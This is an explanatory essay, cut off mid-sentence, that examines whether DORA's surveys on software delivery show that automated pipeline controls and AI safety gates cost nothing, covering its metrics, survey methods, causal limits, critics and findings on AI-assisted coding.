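# Does software delivery research show that automated controls cost nothing?

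## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Software delivery is the work of getting a code change from the developer who wrote it to the people who use the program. Gene Kim, who worked on early surveys of the field, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that a release often took hundreds of error-prone manual steps, and that companies dared attempt one only once a year. A delivery pipeline replaces most of those steps with an automated sequence that carries each change from the developer to running software. The pipeline includes automated controls, which are machine-run checks or limits meant to prevent, catch or contain a harmful change.

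The best-known surveys of software delivery come from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA). DevOps combines the work of developing software with the work of operating it. DORA grew out of research that Kim, Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble were doing in 2013, and it has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. It calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. Some people who teach or sell modern delivery methods go further and say that automated controls do not slow anyone down, and a few writers now apply the argument to safety checks on AI systems. The claim that automated controls cost nothing is much stronger than DORA's claim, so evidence for DORA's claim does not automatically support it.

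### One change through the pipeline

Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. To handle postcodes, she also adds a small open-source library, which is code that outsiders publish for anyone to use.

Before the change leaves her laptop, a secret detector scans it for passwords and access keys, because a key is hard to take back once it has reached the team's shared code store. She then submits the change, and a server builds the program and runs automated tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a test might check that sending a two-kilogram parcel to Leeds costs £4.50. Merging changes often, and building and testing automatically each time, is called continuous integration.

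Other controls run alongside the tests. Static analysis searches the code, without running it, for flaws such as a line that puts a customer's input directly into a database command. A dependency check compares the postcode library, and any libraries it relies on, with public lists of known vulnerabilities. Policy rules enforce conditions the organisation has written in machine-readable form, for instance that no database may accept connections from the open internet, or that someone other than the author must have approved the change.

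The last control is a staged release. The pipeline gives the new version to 1% of shoppers and compares its error rates and completed payments with those of the old version. If the results stay good, the pipeline releases the new version to more shoppers. Otherwise, it restores the old one. This limits the harm from a fault but doesn't prevent it, because a few shoppers will already have encountered the fault.

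Each of these controls can act as a gate, which blocks the change until it passes, or as a warning, which leaves the decision to the developer. One tool often does both. For example, a team may let the dependency check block critical vulnerabilities and only list the rest. The setting greatly affects the burden on developers. A false alarm from a gate holds up a release until somebody clears it, while one from a warning takes only a glance. If developers stop reading the warnings, false alarms take none of their time, but the control no longer catches anything either.

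Failed changes, incidents and vulnerabilities are easy to confuse. If the new code charges every shopper in Scotland twice, the release is a failed change because the team must reverse it at once. The double charging is also an incident, which is an event that actually harms users or the service. If the postcode library contains a flaw that could let an attacker read home addresses, the shop has a vulnerability from the day of release. Unless someone exploits the flaw, there is no incident and the release counts as a success. An incident can also happen without a code change, such as a power cut at the data centre.

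### What DORA measures

DORA now uses five measures. Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, groups them into two factors in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*. In his definitions, "production" means the live system.

| Measure | Definition | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from committing a change to the shared code store until it runs in production | Throughput |
| Deployment frequency | Number of releases in a period, or the time between them | Throughput |
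| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that fails and needs immediate attention | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair or reversal | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned and follow an incident in production | Instability |

Throughput, then, is how many changes reach users and how quickly. Instability is how often releases fail or force unplanned repair work.

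DORA has changed how it classifies recovery time. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) lists it under stability in the 2015 model and under throughput since 2024. In 2023 DORA also narrowed it to failures triggered by a software change, which excludes events such as a power cut. Because DORA now counts speed of repair as part of speed, findings about speed and stability from 2015 and 2025 do not compare quite the same things. Definitions also vary outside DORA. The CD Foundation (2025), a Linux Foundation project, counts any change that results in a fault, an incident or a rollback as a failure, while DORA counts only those that need immediate intervention.

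Change fail rate can also fall without any drop in failures, because it is a ratio. If a team with 10 failures in 100 releases splits the same work into 200 smaller releases and still has 10 failures, its rate halves from 10 to 5 percent. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation study, found several effects of this kind. It warns that when a team reports more frequent releases and a falling fail rate after adopting AI, the cause may be smaller batches and more rework, with no improvement in the software.

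The table does not include vulnerabilities or the severity of failures. A misspelt button that needs a quick fix and a leak of the customer database each add one failed release. The table also has no row for controls or what they cost. DORA acknowledges that a low deployment frequency might come from old and tangled code, bureaucracy or burnout, and that the numbers alone are not enough to identify the cause.

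### Where the claim comes from

DORA's own wording is fairly consistent. Harvey writes that the research has repeatedly shown that "speed and stability are not tradeoffs" and that the measures are "correlated for most teams". He told SiliconANGLE (2025) that throughput and stability move together year after year. In its summary of the 2019 report, DORA rejects the idea of an "inherent trade-off". The word "inherent" matters because a good number of teams that escape a trade-off is enough to show that it isn't inherent. Harvey dates the debunking of the myth to 2015. He also writes that in the first study, in 2014, change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other measures, so the researchers left it out of their definition of performance that year.

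These statements all compare teams with other teams, and none gives the cost of a particular check. DORA's advice about controls, in the 2019 summary, is to replace heavyweight approval by outsiders with review by colleagues, supported by automation, which swaps an expensive control for a cheaper one. An automated check can easily cost less than the committee it replaces and still cost more than no check.

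The stronger claim appears in sources further from the research. A course text from Panaversity calls "guardrails slow us down" a misconception and asserts that DORA's data shows the opposite. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, writes that policy rules in code work "without introducing friction". In *Safe at Any Speed*, Gareth Price, a chief technology officer, offers a more careful version. He argues that tests and the rest of the pipeline do not constrain teams that write code with AI, because easy releases encourage small changes, which are less risky. He concedes that DORA's respondents report on themselves, that DevOps enthusiasts are more likely to respond, and that companies that spent heavily on pipelines and then failed are no longer there to write about it. Not all engineers at large companies make the stronger claim. Brooker (2022), in *Software Deployment, Speed,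 and Safety*, mentions that around 2015 he wrote the official internal guidance at Amazon Web Services on "balancing" speed and safety, which implies a trade-off between them.

Some authors apply the software argument to AI. Ranjbar (2025), in *Shipping Responsible AI Without Slowing Down*, proposes that teams put AI safety into the pipeline they already trust, with a gate that blocks any release whose safety scores have fallen, a staged release and a rehearsed rollback. The article concludes that "It isn't slower; it's saner", but offers no measurements of delay. In its worked example, a model that sorts insurance claims encounters unfamiliar supplier codes, and the control sends that whole segment to human reviewers. This may well be the right response, but it adds to the reviewers' work.

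Lightspeed's *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025) draws on security instead, arguing that early investment in security enabled the move to cloud computing rather than slowing it, and that safety will do the same for AI. Lightspeed is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and several security companies, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. Its evidence is mostly revenue, such as the $500 million annual rate that Anthropic's Claude Code reached within about three months. Those sales suggest that customers trusted the product, but they don't show how long any safety check delayed a release. Hornbeek's *The Role of DevOps in Responsible and Effective AI Systems* makes a narrower case that is easier to defend. It argues that AI governance should move into the pipeline as security did, because review at the end came too late and took too long, but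 it does not suggest that the move would be free.

### Three meanings of "cost nothing"

"A control costs nothing" could mean that it has no marginal cost, so adding it brings no delay, work or computing. It could also mean that it has no net cost, because it saves at least as much as it takes. Or it could mean only what DORA claims, which is that no trade-off is visible between teams, since those with high throughput do not have higher instability.

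Net cost is simple enough to write down:

net cost = running cost + waiting + triage + upkeep − repairs avoided − harm avoided

Running cost covers computing and licences. Waiting is the time people lose while the control runs or blocks them. Triage is the time they spend deciding which alarms are real, and upkeep is the work of fixing broken tests and updating rules. These four together make up the marginal cost. Repairs avoided are the fixes the team no longer has to make later, at greater expense, and harm avoided is the loss that incidents would otherwise cause users and the company. All six have to be converted to the same unit, which takes some guesswork.

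In an invented example, a team releases 500 changes a month and adds a static analysis gate that takes six minutes per change. Developers fill half of that time with other work, so they lose 25 hours a month waiting. The gate also raises 20 alarms a month, which take half an hour each to sort out, or 10 hours in total. Upkeep takes 5 hours, and the computing bill equals 2 hours' pay. The marginal cost is therefore 42 hours' pay a month.

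The gate saves 40 hours a month by stopping four faults that would each have taken 10 hours to repair after release. The team also guesses that it prevents one serious incident every 200 months, with a loss equal to 2,400 hours' pay, which averages 12 hours a month. The net cost is therefore 42 − 40 − 12 = −10 hours a month, so the gate has no net cost even though it has a marginal cost.

That result depends on the guess about the rare incident. Without it, the gate takes two hours a month more than it saves. A team also has less evidence for that guess than for any other number in the calculation. The team spends all 42 hours, but part of the benefit goes to customers.

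If a more careful team used the same gate, and it stopped one fault a month instead of four, the net loss would be 42 − 10 − 12 = 20 hours a month. This team might make its 500 releases with a change fail rate of 2 percent, while a neighbouring team without the gate releases once a month and fails one time in six. A survey of the two would find no trade-off, because the team with the gate is faster and fails less often. But the gate still loses that team time every month, and its speed and low fail rate come from something else, perhaps the small size of its changes. DORA's measures would not reveal the lost time either, since six minutes adds less than half a percent to a lead time of one day.

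### Five premises

To get from DORA's finding to the conclusion that AI developers can add safety gates without giving up speed, five things have to be true:

1. Teams that deliver quickly also fail less often.
2. Their automated controls are the reason.
3. Security checks in the pipeline reduce security incidents.
4. The costs of the checks are negligible, or the savings repay them.
5. Safety gates on AI systems resemble these checks closely enough for the findings to carry over.

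If fast teams fail less often, that is enough to support the claim that no trade-off is visible between teams. In 2016, DORA reported that high performers released 200 times as often as low performers, with a third of their change fail rate. But a manager deciding whether to add a control needs to know whether controls cause this difference. Kim's account of what early high performers had in common includes automated builds and tests, software built so that each team could release alone, and a culture of learning. Any of these might be the main cause.

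Security needs separate evidence because a vulnerability can sit in production for years without affecting the change fail rate. Even proof that tests reduce failed releases would not show that scanning reduces break-ins. Counting the vulnerabilities that scanners find would not show this either, since most of them might never have led to an incident. The premise about costs is the same net-cost formula, which can be true for some controls and not others.

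Practitioners disagree most openly about the step to AI. John Willis, co-author of *The DevOps Handbook*, said on the podcast Pop Goes the Stack that delivery pipelines used to be "reasonably deterministic" and that AI has ended this. Unlike the price of the parcel to Leeds, a chatbot's reply to a distressed customer has no single correct value, and whether it is harmful can depend on meaning and context that no fixed rule reliably recognises. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 considered the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices a very stupid mistake. The post, partly a reply to him, says that almost no one working on the alignment of artificial general intelligence is urging colleagues to write a specification. Automated tests need at least a small one.

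Kelts and Sharma (2023) examine the same step through working habits in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*. They think responsible AI development needs thorough documentation and deliberate delay, both of which fast, iterative software teams resist. They would embed safety experts in those teams and accept that this would slow development somewhat.

AI safety checks could be cheap even if the comparison with software fails. Without using delivery research, Wilson (2024) estimates in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini. She concludes that this is too little to slow innovation, but her estimate doesn't account for delays. Some proposed gates are designed to impose a delay. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days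 of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers wait a fixed period before using a new version of a covered model internally for anything except safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

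## Do fast teams also fail less often?

In Puppet and DORA's *2016 State of DevOps Report* (2016), high performers released 200 times as often as low performers and had a change fail rate one-third as high. Their lead times were also 2,555 times shorter, and they recovered from failures 24 times faster. These figures come from a survey that DORA ran with Puppet, a company that made automation software. About 4,600 people took part, and they answered the questions on speed and failure for the main application or service they worked on.

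These multiples look more precise than they are. Respondents chose ranges, such as "between once per month and once every six months", and the researchers turned each range into a single number. They assumed that high performers, who release on demand, release four times a day, or 1,460 times a year. For low performers, they averaged two and 12 releases a year to get seven. Dividing 1,460 by seven gives about 209, which they rounded to 200. The lead-time figure compares one hour with three and a half months, or about 2,555 hours. For recovery, they counted "less than one day" as a day and "less than one hour" as an hour.

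High performers release several times a day and low performers a few times a year, and no reasonable choice of numbers to represent those answers would close the gap. The gap in change fail rate is less certain. High performers chose the range 0–15% and low performers 16–30%, and the researchers compared the midpoints, 7.5% and 23%. But the actual rates could be as close as 15% and 16%.

A lower failure rate doesn't mean fewer failures. If each release counts as one change, then by the researchers' 2016 figures a high performer has about 110 failed releases a year (7.5% of 1,460) and a low performer has fewer than two (23% of seven). If each failure lasts an hour for the high performer and a day for the low performer, the high performer's service is impaired for 110 hours a year and the low performer's for about 39. These are rough upper limits, and a fault in a small change may affect fewer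 users than a fault in six months' work released at once, but the high performer's users may still see more failures. The same calculation for 2017 strongly favours the high performer, with 110 hours against about 1,180, because low performers in that survey released more often, failed at a higher rate and took longer to recover than those in 2016.

### The groups in the middle

The headline multiples leave out the medium performers, who in 2016 released several times as often as the low performers but also had a higher failure rate. Medium performers released between once a week and once a month, and 31–45% of their changes failed, compared with 16–30% for low performers.

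A year later the low performers seemed to have sped up. In Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report*, they released between once a week and once a month, up from between once a month and once every six months. Their lead times had fallen from between one and six months to between one week and one month. But their change fail rate had risen to 31–45%, and their recovery time had grown from less than a day to between a day and a week. High performers now released 46 times as often as low performers, down from 200 times, but the gap in fail rate had widened from threefold to fivefold.

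The researchers speculated that low performers were under pressure to release faster and did not invest enough in quality. They wrote that high performers get both speed and stability by building quality in from the start. If this is right, some teams do become less stable when they speed up, at least when they neglect quality.

Another possible explanation is that teams like those in the medium group of 2016 were sorted into the low group in 2017, and the slow teams of 2016 did not become faster and worse. DORA does not follow the same teams from year to year, and it sorts the answers into new groups each time. The low group of 2017 reported the same ranges as the medium group of 2016 for release frequency, lead time and change fail rate, and differed only in taking longer to recover.

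Later surveys had similarly uneven results. The table gives each group's change fail rate, with the fastest group on the left. The figures in the third row probably date from 2021 and come from Octopus Deploy, which sells release software. The 2023 figures come from DZone, a site for developers, and the last row is from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024).

| Survey | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
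|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | no such group | 0–15% | 31–45% | 16–30% |
| 2017 | no such group | 0–15% | 0–15% | 31–45% |
| Probably 2021 | 0–15% | 16–30% | 16–30% | 16–30% |
| 2023 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 64% |
| 2024 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

In every row the fastest group has the lowest fail rate, although it ties for lowest in 2017. This is the best evidence that fast teams fail less often. But DORA uses fail rates as well as speed to form the groups, which explains part of the pattern, because a fast team with many failures may end up outside the top group.

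Below the top group, speed does not reliably predict stability. In the third row, teams that released weekly to monthly reported the same range of failures as teams that released less than once every six months. In 2023 the medium and low groups gave identical ranges for release frequency and lead time, yet the medium group failed 15% of the time and the low group 64%. Something other than speed must explain a difference that large. Octopus Deploy nevertheless concluded from the 2023 groups that the trend of better groups doing better on both speed and stability was "as strong as ever".

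The 2024 survey contains the clearest exception. Its high performers released between once a day and once a week, and 20% of their releases failed. Its medium performers released between once a week and once a month, and 10% of their releases failed. Both groups recovered in less than a day. DORA ranked the faster group higher, so anyone who sees only the labels will assume that high performers fail less often than medium performers. DORA explained its choice openly and added that there may be no universal answer to whether frequent releases or fewer failures are better, because that depends on the application and what its users expect. DX (2024), which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, also drew attention to the choice.

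The medium performers were the largest group, at 35% of respondents, and the high performers made up another 22%. DORA also reported that more than half of the teams differed in throughput and stability, so it began to treat the two as separate factors. It still maintained that they were correlated within all four groups.

### The seven profiles of 2025

In 2025 DORA replaced the four performance levels with seven team profiles based on eight measures, including throughput, instability, burnout, friction at work and how well the product served its users. Two teams that release equally often and fail equally often can now have different profiles if one of them is burned out.

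| Profile | Share of respondents | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational challenges | 10% | Low | Low |
| 2. Legacy bottleneck | 11% | Regular updates | Low |
| 3. Constrained by process | 17% | Inefficient processes take up much of the team's effort | High |
| 4. High impact, low cadence | 7% | Low | Low |
| 5. Stable and methodical | 15% | Low | High |
| 6. Pragmatic performers | 20% | Better than average | High |
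| 7. Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | High | High |

DORA takes the pragmatic performers and the harmonious high-achievers, together about 40% of the sample, as powerful evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. These profiles do show that many people report both, but "speed" is relative here. Only 23% of all respondents said their organisation released at least once a day. Even if all of them belonged to these two profiles, the other respondents in the profiles, about 17% of the sample, would be on teams that release less often than that. Many of DORA's best performers are therefore faster than average but release much less often than the high performers of 2016, who released several times a day.

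The stable and methodical teams are slow, but they report good products, valuable work and low burnout. They are evidence against the idea that a team must release quickly to be stable. They don't refute DORA, though, because a team may choose not to release often even if it could do so safely. The teams constrained by process are also stable, but they report high burnout and little value for customers. DORA attributes this to inefficient processes but doesn't separate manual approvals from automated checks, so we can't tell from this profile whether automated controls contribute to the problems.

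DORA chose a poor example, profile 4, to show that "speed without stability" is dangerous and unsustainable. It describes these teams as having low throughput and high instability, and its name for them includes the words "low cadence", so they lack both speed and stability. The legacy bottleneck teams, which ship regular updates and spend much of their time reacting to failures, would have been a better example.

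About 57% of respondents are in profiles that are both fast and stable or neither (1, 4, 6 and 7). Another 15% are stable but slow. The other 28% are harder to place because DORA describes their speed only loosely. DORA's chart also suggests that the profiles differ less in speed than in how often their releases go wrong. Its axis markings run from −0.3 to 0.3 for throughput and from −0.5 to 1.5 for instability, so if the two scales are comparable, even the slowest and fastest profiles are fairly close in speed.

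### AI-assisted coding as a test

Established fast teams differ from slow ones in many ways. AI coding tools allow something closer to a test of whether speed itself brings stability, because they speed up coding in all kinds of teams, including those that haven't changed their pipelines. If it does, teams that got faster with AI should also have failed less often. But if stability depends on other things that fast teams have, a sudden increase in code could raise both speed and failures.

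In 2024, DORA published the first large estimate of how AI adoption relates to software delivery. Each 25% increase in adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, which DORA later restated as a 7.2% rise in instability. This surprised the researchers, because AI adoption was also associated with better code, better documentation and faster reviews, all of which had predicted better delivery in earlier years. They suggested that AI lets developers write much more code in the same time, so each change gets larger, and larger changes are slower to release and more likely to fail. If so, speed and stability still moved together, because larger changes reduced both.

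In 2025, speed and stability did not improve together. DORA found that people who relied more on AI reported higher throughput but also higher instability. By then, 90% of respondents used AI at work, with a median of two hours on their most recent working day. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) and TechTarget's *Google DORA* both reported that AI no longer slowed delivery but that the problem with stability remained.

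Harvey (2025) summarised the finding in *DORA 2025*: AI improves throughput, "but often at the cost of stability". This describes a trade-off between speed and stability, which the programme Harvey heads calls a myth. The two statements can both be true, because some teams may have pipelines good enough to handle the extra code even though AI adoption is associated with more failures on average. DORA similarly argues that teams have adapted to gain speed, but the systems around them have not yet developed enough to manage it safely.

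DORA measured AI adoption by asking people how much they relied on AI, how far they trusted its output and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. It then compared people with similar traits, environments and processes. Everyone answered at a single point in time, so the estimate doesn't rule out that people who work on unstable services turn to AI more often, perhaps because they have more to fix.

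DORA found no sign that instability does less harm where people use AI heavily. It still went with worse products and more burnout, whatever the level of AI adoption. DORA was testing the argument that the extra failures might do little damage if AI helps a team repair faults within minutes.

Newer figures on AI and delivery come from CircleCI, which sells a continuous integration service. In *Don't Panic*, Meiss (2026) presented results from the company's analysis of 28 million workflows, which are automated sequences of builds and tests. Throughput rose by 59% in a year, but the top 5% of teams accounted for almost all of the increase. The median team gained 4% and the bottom quarter gained nothing. Kim describes a similar split in an AI pilot at Adidas in his foreword to DORA's 2025 report. Teams that could work independently and got fast feedback became 20–30% more productive, while those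 tied to the company's central planning software gained little or nothing. These figures cover only speed, but they suggest that AI has sped up far fewer teams than the average implies.

*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros, which sells engineering analytics, draws on records from the tools of 22,000 developers. In its 2026 results, merged changes per developer rose by 16%, while bugs per developer rose by 54% and incidents per merge request by 243%. (A merge request, which Faros calls a pull request, is a proposed change that a colleague reviews.) Together, the increases in merged changes and in incidents per merge request would mean roughly four times as many incidents per developer. Median review time rose by 441%, so the extra code also created a queue at this control.

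Faros sells tools for finding such problems, so it has an interest in reporting them, and the size of the increases calls for caution. But Faros used logs and DORA used a questionnaire, and both found more failures alongside more output. In mid-2026, DX's podcast *AI in engineering* (2026) reported that AI now writes more than half of merged code, and raised concerns about the size of changes, developers' confidence in them and failure rates.

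InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls across the engineering organisation. The company changed its testing, its monitoring of live software, its capacity to reverse releases, the way it prioritises workloads and its automated maintenance. It evidently thought that controls built for the old volume of changes would not be enough for the new one, so going faster required extra work. The doubling of merged changes doesn't by itself show how many of them fail. But if Spotify's failure rate stayed level, a survey would record higher throughput with no loss of stability, and neither figure would reflect the work of adapting the controls.

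The 2025 survey seems to be DORA's latest evidence on both factors. In July 2026 the newest report on DORA's website was a guide to calculating the return on AI-assisted development. *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), an episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, dates the guide to May. The hosts say the guide warns of a dip in productivity in the first one to three months after a team adopts AI, before output climbs.

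### What follows if both are possible

DORA has found many teams that are among the best at both speed and stability, so teams do not inherently have to give up one to get the other. This matters to managers who release rarely because they think it is the only way to release safely.

Even if faster teams fail less often than slower ones, a particular team may fail more often when it speeds up. Suppose one team releases monthly and 20% of its releases fail, while another releases daily and 5% fail. Both then double their pace by spending less time on testing, and their failure rates rise to 25% and 7%. A survey taken afterwards would still show the faster team failing less often, even though following either team through the change would show its failure rate rising as it sped up.

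Whether a team can speed up without losing stability also depends on how much unnecessary delay it has left to remove. If finished changes wait three weeks for a committee that rarely catches anything, the team can drop the wait and lose almost no stability. It might even become more stable, because its changes would be smaller. A team that has already removed such delays may have to choose between a slow test that catches real faults and a faster release. DORA's fast, stable teams may have got where they are by removing waste. If so, their success shows what slower teams could gain, but not what a team would give up by adding another control.

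Following individual applications over time would help distinguish these cases. DORA and Octopus Deploy both recommend this to teams as the most useful comparison, because teams and applications differ from one another in too many ways. The performance groups and profiles, however, compare different teams at a single moment.

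## Do the surveys show that controls cause the result?

DORA's surveys are consistent with automated controls making teams faster and more stable, but they don't establish it. Capable teams may be more likely to have both good controls and good results. DORA admits much of this when describing its methods, though some of its admirers have been less careful. An endorsement at the front of *Accelerate* (2018), the book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim that popularised the early surveys, credits them with proving causation as well as correlation.

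### From answers to findings

DORA publicises its survey through blog posts, emails and social media, and asks people to pass it on. It also uses a panel to reach industries and groups that this publicity misses. In both 2024 and 2025, the publicity alone brought in enough responses for the analysis, and the panel supplemented them. DevOps enthusiasts are therefore probably overrepresented, as Price concedes. If teams whose new controls worked well are more likely to answer than teams whose controls disappointed them, controls will look better than they are.

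Derek DeBellis, DORA's lead researcher, told DX that his team starts with about 700 possible questions, had cut the survey to under 15 minutes, and was aiming for ten. To cover more topics, DORA randomly assigns respondents to different sets of questions. This is the only random assignment in the research, and nobody randomly assigns teams to use a control or go without it.

DORA usually combines several questions into one score. If the answers to a group of questions rise and fall together, it treats them as signs of a single underlying quality, which statisticians call a factor. Throughput, for example, combines release frequency, lead time and recovery time. The "IT performance" factor that Forsgren and Humble described in a 2016 TechBeacon article contained only the same three measures. It left out change fail rate, as the researchers had in 2014. Forsgren and Humble also reported that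 continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software always ready for release, improved IT performance. Automated tests are a large part of continuous delivery, so this seems to be evidence for controls, but the factor did not include failed changes.

DORA also sorts respondents into clusters with similar answers, and it derived its performance levels and seven profiles from these clusters. DeBellis tries four ways of clustering and has more confidence in the result if three of them agree. Their agreement suggests that the groups don't just result from the choice of method, but it doesn't explain why a team is in one group and not another.

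To estimate the effect of a practice, DORA draws a causal diagram, with arrows from each factor to whatever the researchers believe it affects. DORA (2024) illustrates this with ice cream and shark attacks. On hot days people eat more ice cream and also go to the beach, so both are more common. The diagram therefore has an arrow from temperature to each, which tells the analyst to compare days that were equally hot. DORA does the same for teams by regression, which estimates how results differ between respondents who differ in one practice but are alike in, say, company size and the age of their software.

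DORA has not recently used this method to study automated controls. It built the 2025 diagram mainly to estimate the effects of AI adoption. The seven practices in its model of AI capabilities include version control and working in small batches, but no automated tests or security gates. Another of the seven is a good internal platform, meaning the shared tools a company provides for its developers. Such a platform may well run automated checks, but any estimate of its effect also includes the effects of everything else it does.

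*Accelerate* bases its claims about controls on earlier surveys, which the researchers analysed with one large statistical model. In 2023 DORA replaced it with many small models, partly because adjusting for the wrong variable in a large model can create relationships that aren't real.

### What adjustment can and cannot fix

Suppose half of all teams are strong, with skilled developers and well-organised code, and half are weak. A new control slows both kinds of team and reduces failures in both.

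| Team | Releases a week | Change fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, without the control | 10 | 6% |
| Strong, with the control | 9 | 4% |
| Weak, without the control | 2 | 20% |
| Weak, with the control | 1.5 | 15% |

Strong teams have more time to set up new tools, so 80% of them adopt the control, compared with 20% of weak teams. Adopters are therefore 80% strong teams and 20% weak teams, and they average 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 7.5 releases a week. Among teams without the control, the proportions are reversed, and the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The control therefore appears to double release speed, even though it slowed every team that adopted it.

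The survey would also overstate the control's benefit. Adopters have an average fail rate of 6.2% and the other teams 17.2%, a gap of 11 percentage points. The control actually lowers the rate by 2 points in strong teams and 5 in weak ones, an average of 3.5.

Researchers who know which teams are strong can get the right answer by comparing strong teams with strong teams and weak teams with weak ones. But no survey directly records which teams are strong, so researchers have to use stand-ins, such as years of experience or the resources available to the team. Suppose a stand-in classifies 80% of teams correctly, whether or not they have the control. The table shows how adopters compare with other teams when researchers use this stand-in.

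| Comparison | Difference in releases a week | Difference in fail rate |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +3.9 | −11 points |
| Adjusted with the stand-in | +2.7 | −9 points |
| Adjusted for actual strength | −0.75 | −3.5 points |

Even a fairly good stand-in removes only about a quarter of the error in the speed figure, and the control still appears to make teams faster.

Something similar could easily happen in DORA's data. In 2025 DORA explained that a service critical to a company attracts attention and money, which may pay for automated testing and also improve both speed and stability. Teams that run critical services would then have more tests and better results even if the tests contributed nothing. DORA includes criticality in its model, but 52% of respondents gave the highest possible answer when asked how much an outage of their service would affect the company. Adjusting for criticality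 can't distinguish a payment system from a moderately important internal tool if both teams gave that answer.

In early research, Forsgren and Humble reported that open-source tools for managing server settings were correlated with IT performance, while commercial tools were not. The open-source tools may have been better, but teams free to choose their own tools may also be better in other ways. The correlation fits both explanations.

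Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If a test suite helps because it encourages developers to make smaller changes, a researcher who compares only teams with equally small changes will miss that benefit. DORA uses its diagrams to decide which factors to adjust for and which to leave out, and it notes that the adjustment works only if the diagram is correct.

Researchers can partly test a causal diagram by checking whether the things it implies are unrelated really are unrelated in the data. But these checks often can't show which way an arrow should point. In the worked example that DORA published in 2025, AI adoption makes people more effective, while experience, resources and stable priorities influence both. If we reverse the main arrow, so that effective people adopt more AI, the new diagram predicts the same correlations and fits the data equally well. The same problem applies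 to controls, because a team that already delivers quickly may have more time to write tests.

DORA's 2024 report uses John Stuart Mill's three conditions for causation: the cause and effect must vary together, the cause must come first, and other explanations must be ruled out. DORA is confident about the first condition. It calls the order of events "theoretical", because the survey collects data at only one point in time, and it describes its work on other explanations as a highly theoretical exercise. DORA also says it ran no longitudinal study or proper experiment. In 2025 it called its results "principled comparisons".

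DORA's method is also poorly suited to showing that a control causes no delay. DeBellis told DX that his team disregards effects too small to matter in practice, such as anything within 0.2 either way on a ten-point scale. In 2025 DORA also started each estimate by assuming the effect was probably small, because it would rather miss a real effect than report a false one. This is sensible for a team that recommends practices to thousands of companies. But such an analysis will tend to miss a small delay from one control, so there may be a slowdown even if DORA finds none.

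### Criticisms of the surveys

Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, suspects that DORA's respondents guess, because he has asked hundreds of people for software data and found that most have none. In *DevOps Metrics*, Forsgren and Kersten reply to this kind of doubt that the questions require little precision. The options for release frequency are far apart, and people can generally tell whether they release weekly, monthly or yearly.

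That is convincing for release frequency, but a failure rate is harder to estimate because a respondent has to know how many releases failed and what counts as a failure. Bryan Finster, an engineer who has long promoted continuous delivery, complains in *Are You Using or About to Use DORA metrics?*, a post reprinted by Faros AI, that most commercial dashboards count only outages and rollbacks. He reads *Accelerate* as counting any change that causes a defect. Two teams with identical records could therefore report different rates.

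Forsgren and Kersten also advise companies to survey the people who do the work, because executives tend to overestimate how advanced their organisations are. In DORA's 2024 sample, 23% of respondents were managers and 9% were senior executives, so about a third came from groups that Forsgren and Kersten would rather not survey. Some of those managers no doubt work closely with the pipeline.

A more serious objection, made on HackerNoon by Junade Ali, who has run surveys of software engineers, is that people who feel good about their workplace may give favourable answers to every question. If they exaggerate both their controls and their results, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* cites a survey in which 94% of software engineers rated their own performance as average or above. That figure proves little, since most people could be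 about average. In an older study mentioned in the same article, up to 42% of engineers placed themselves in the top 5%, which is stronger evidence that engineers overrate themselves.

If everyone exaggerates equally, comparisons between teams are still valid. Ali's argument holds only if some people exaggerate more than others, which seems likely. Factor analysis doesn't solve this problem, because a generally cheerful respondent makes the answers correlate more strongly. A good mood can also affect answers without anyone lying, so the problem remains despite Forsgren and Kersten's point that many people would have to lie to distort a survey, while one administrator could falsify a log.

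DORA's AI results suggest that respondents' mood doesn't fully explain their answers, though. In 2025, heavy users of AI reported higher throughput but also more failures. If satisfied respondents simply gave good answers to everything, these users would have reported fewer failures.

Ali and Jones both object to the lack of data. Ali notes that members of the British Polling Council must publish their questions and full tables within two working days of publishing their research, while DORA publishes only its report. Jones, writing about the 2015 survey, had not seen the questions. DORA has since become much more open. The 2025 report includes the questions behind its main outcomes, an explanation of its diagram and computer code for the analysis. Outsiders can use the code to repeat the procedure, but only on invented data, so they can't check the findings.

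Ali also argues that Puppet and Google Cloud, the companies behind the research, profit when developers release more often. That is a reason for caution, but DORA reported in 2024 that AI adoption was associated with slower and less stable delivery, even though Google sells AI. Ali is wrong to say that DORA's measures are entirely about speed, since one of them, change fail rate, is not. He makes a stronger point about aviation software, which is very reliable and rarely updated. Like the slow but stable teams in DORA's own surveys, it is a counterexample to the idea that reliability requires frequent releases, but it doesn't show whether any particular control helps.

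Jones's most useful criticism concerns cost. He traces the theory in Forsgren and Humble's 2015 paper to a model that companies use to decide how much stock to order. A team that saves up finished changes pays a holding cost, because nobody benefits from them yet. A team that releases often pays the transaction cost (building, testing and deploying) more often. In the textbook version of the model, a team that finishes D changes a month and releases them in batches of Q has a monthly cost of

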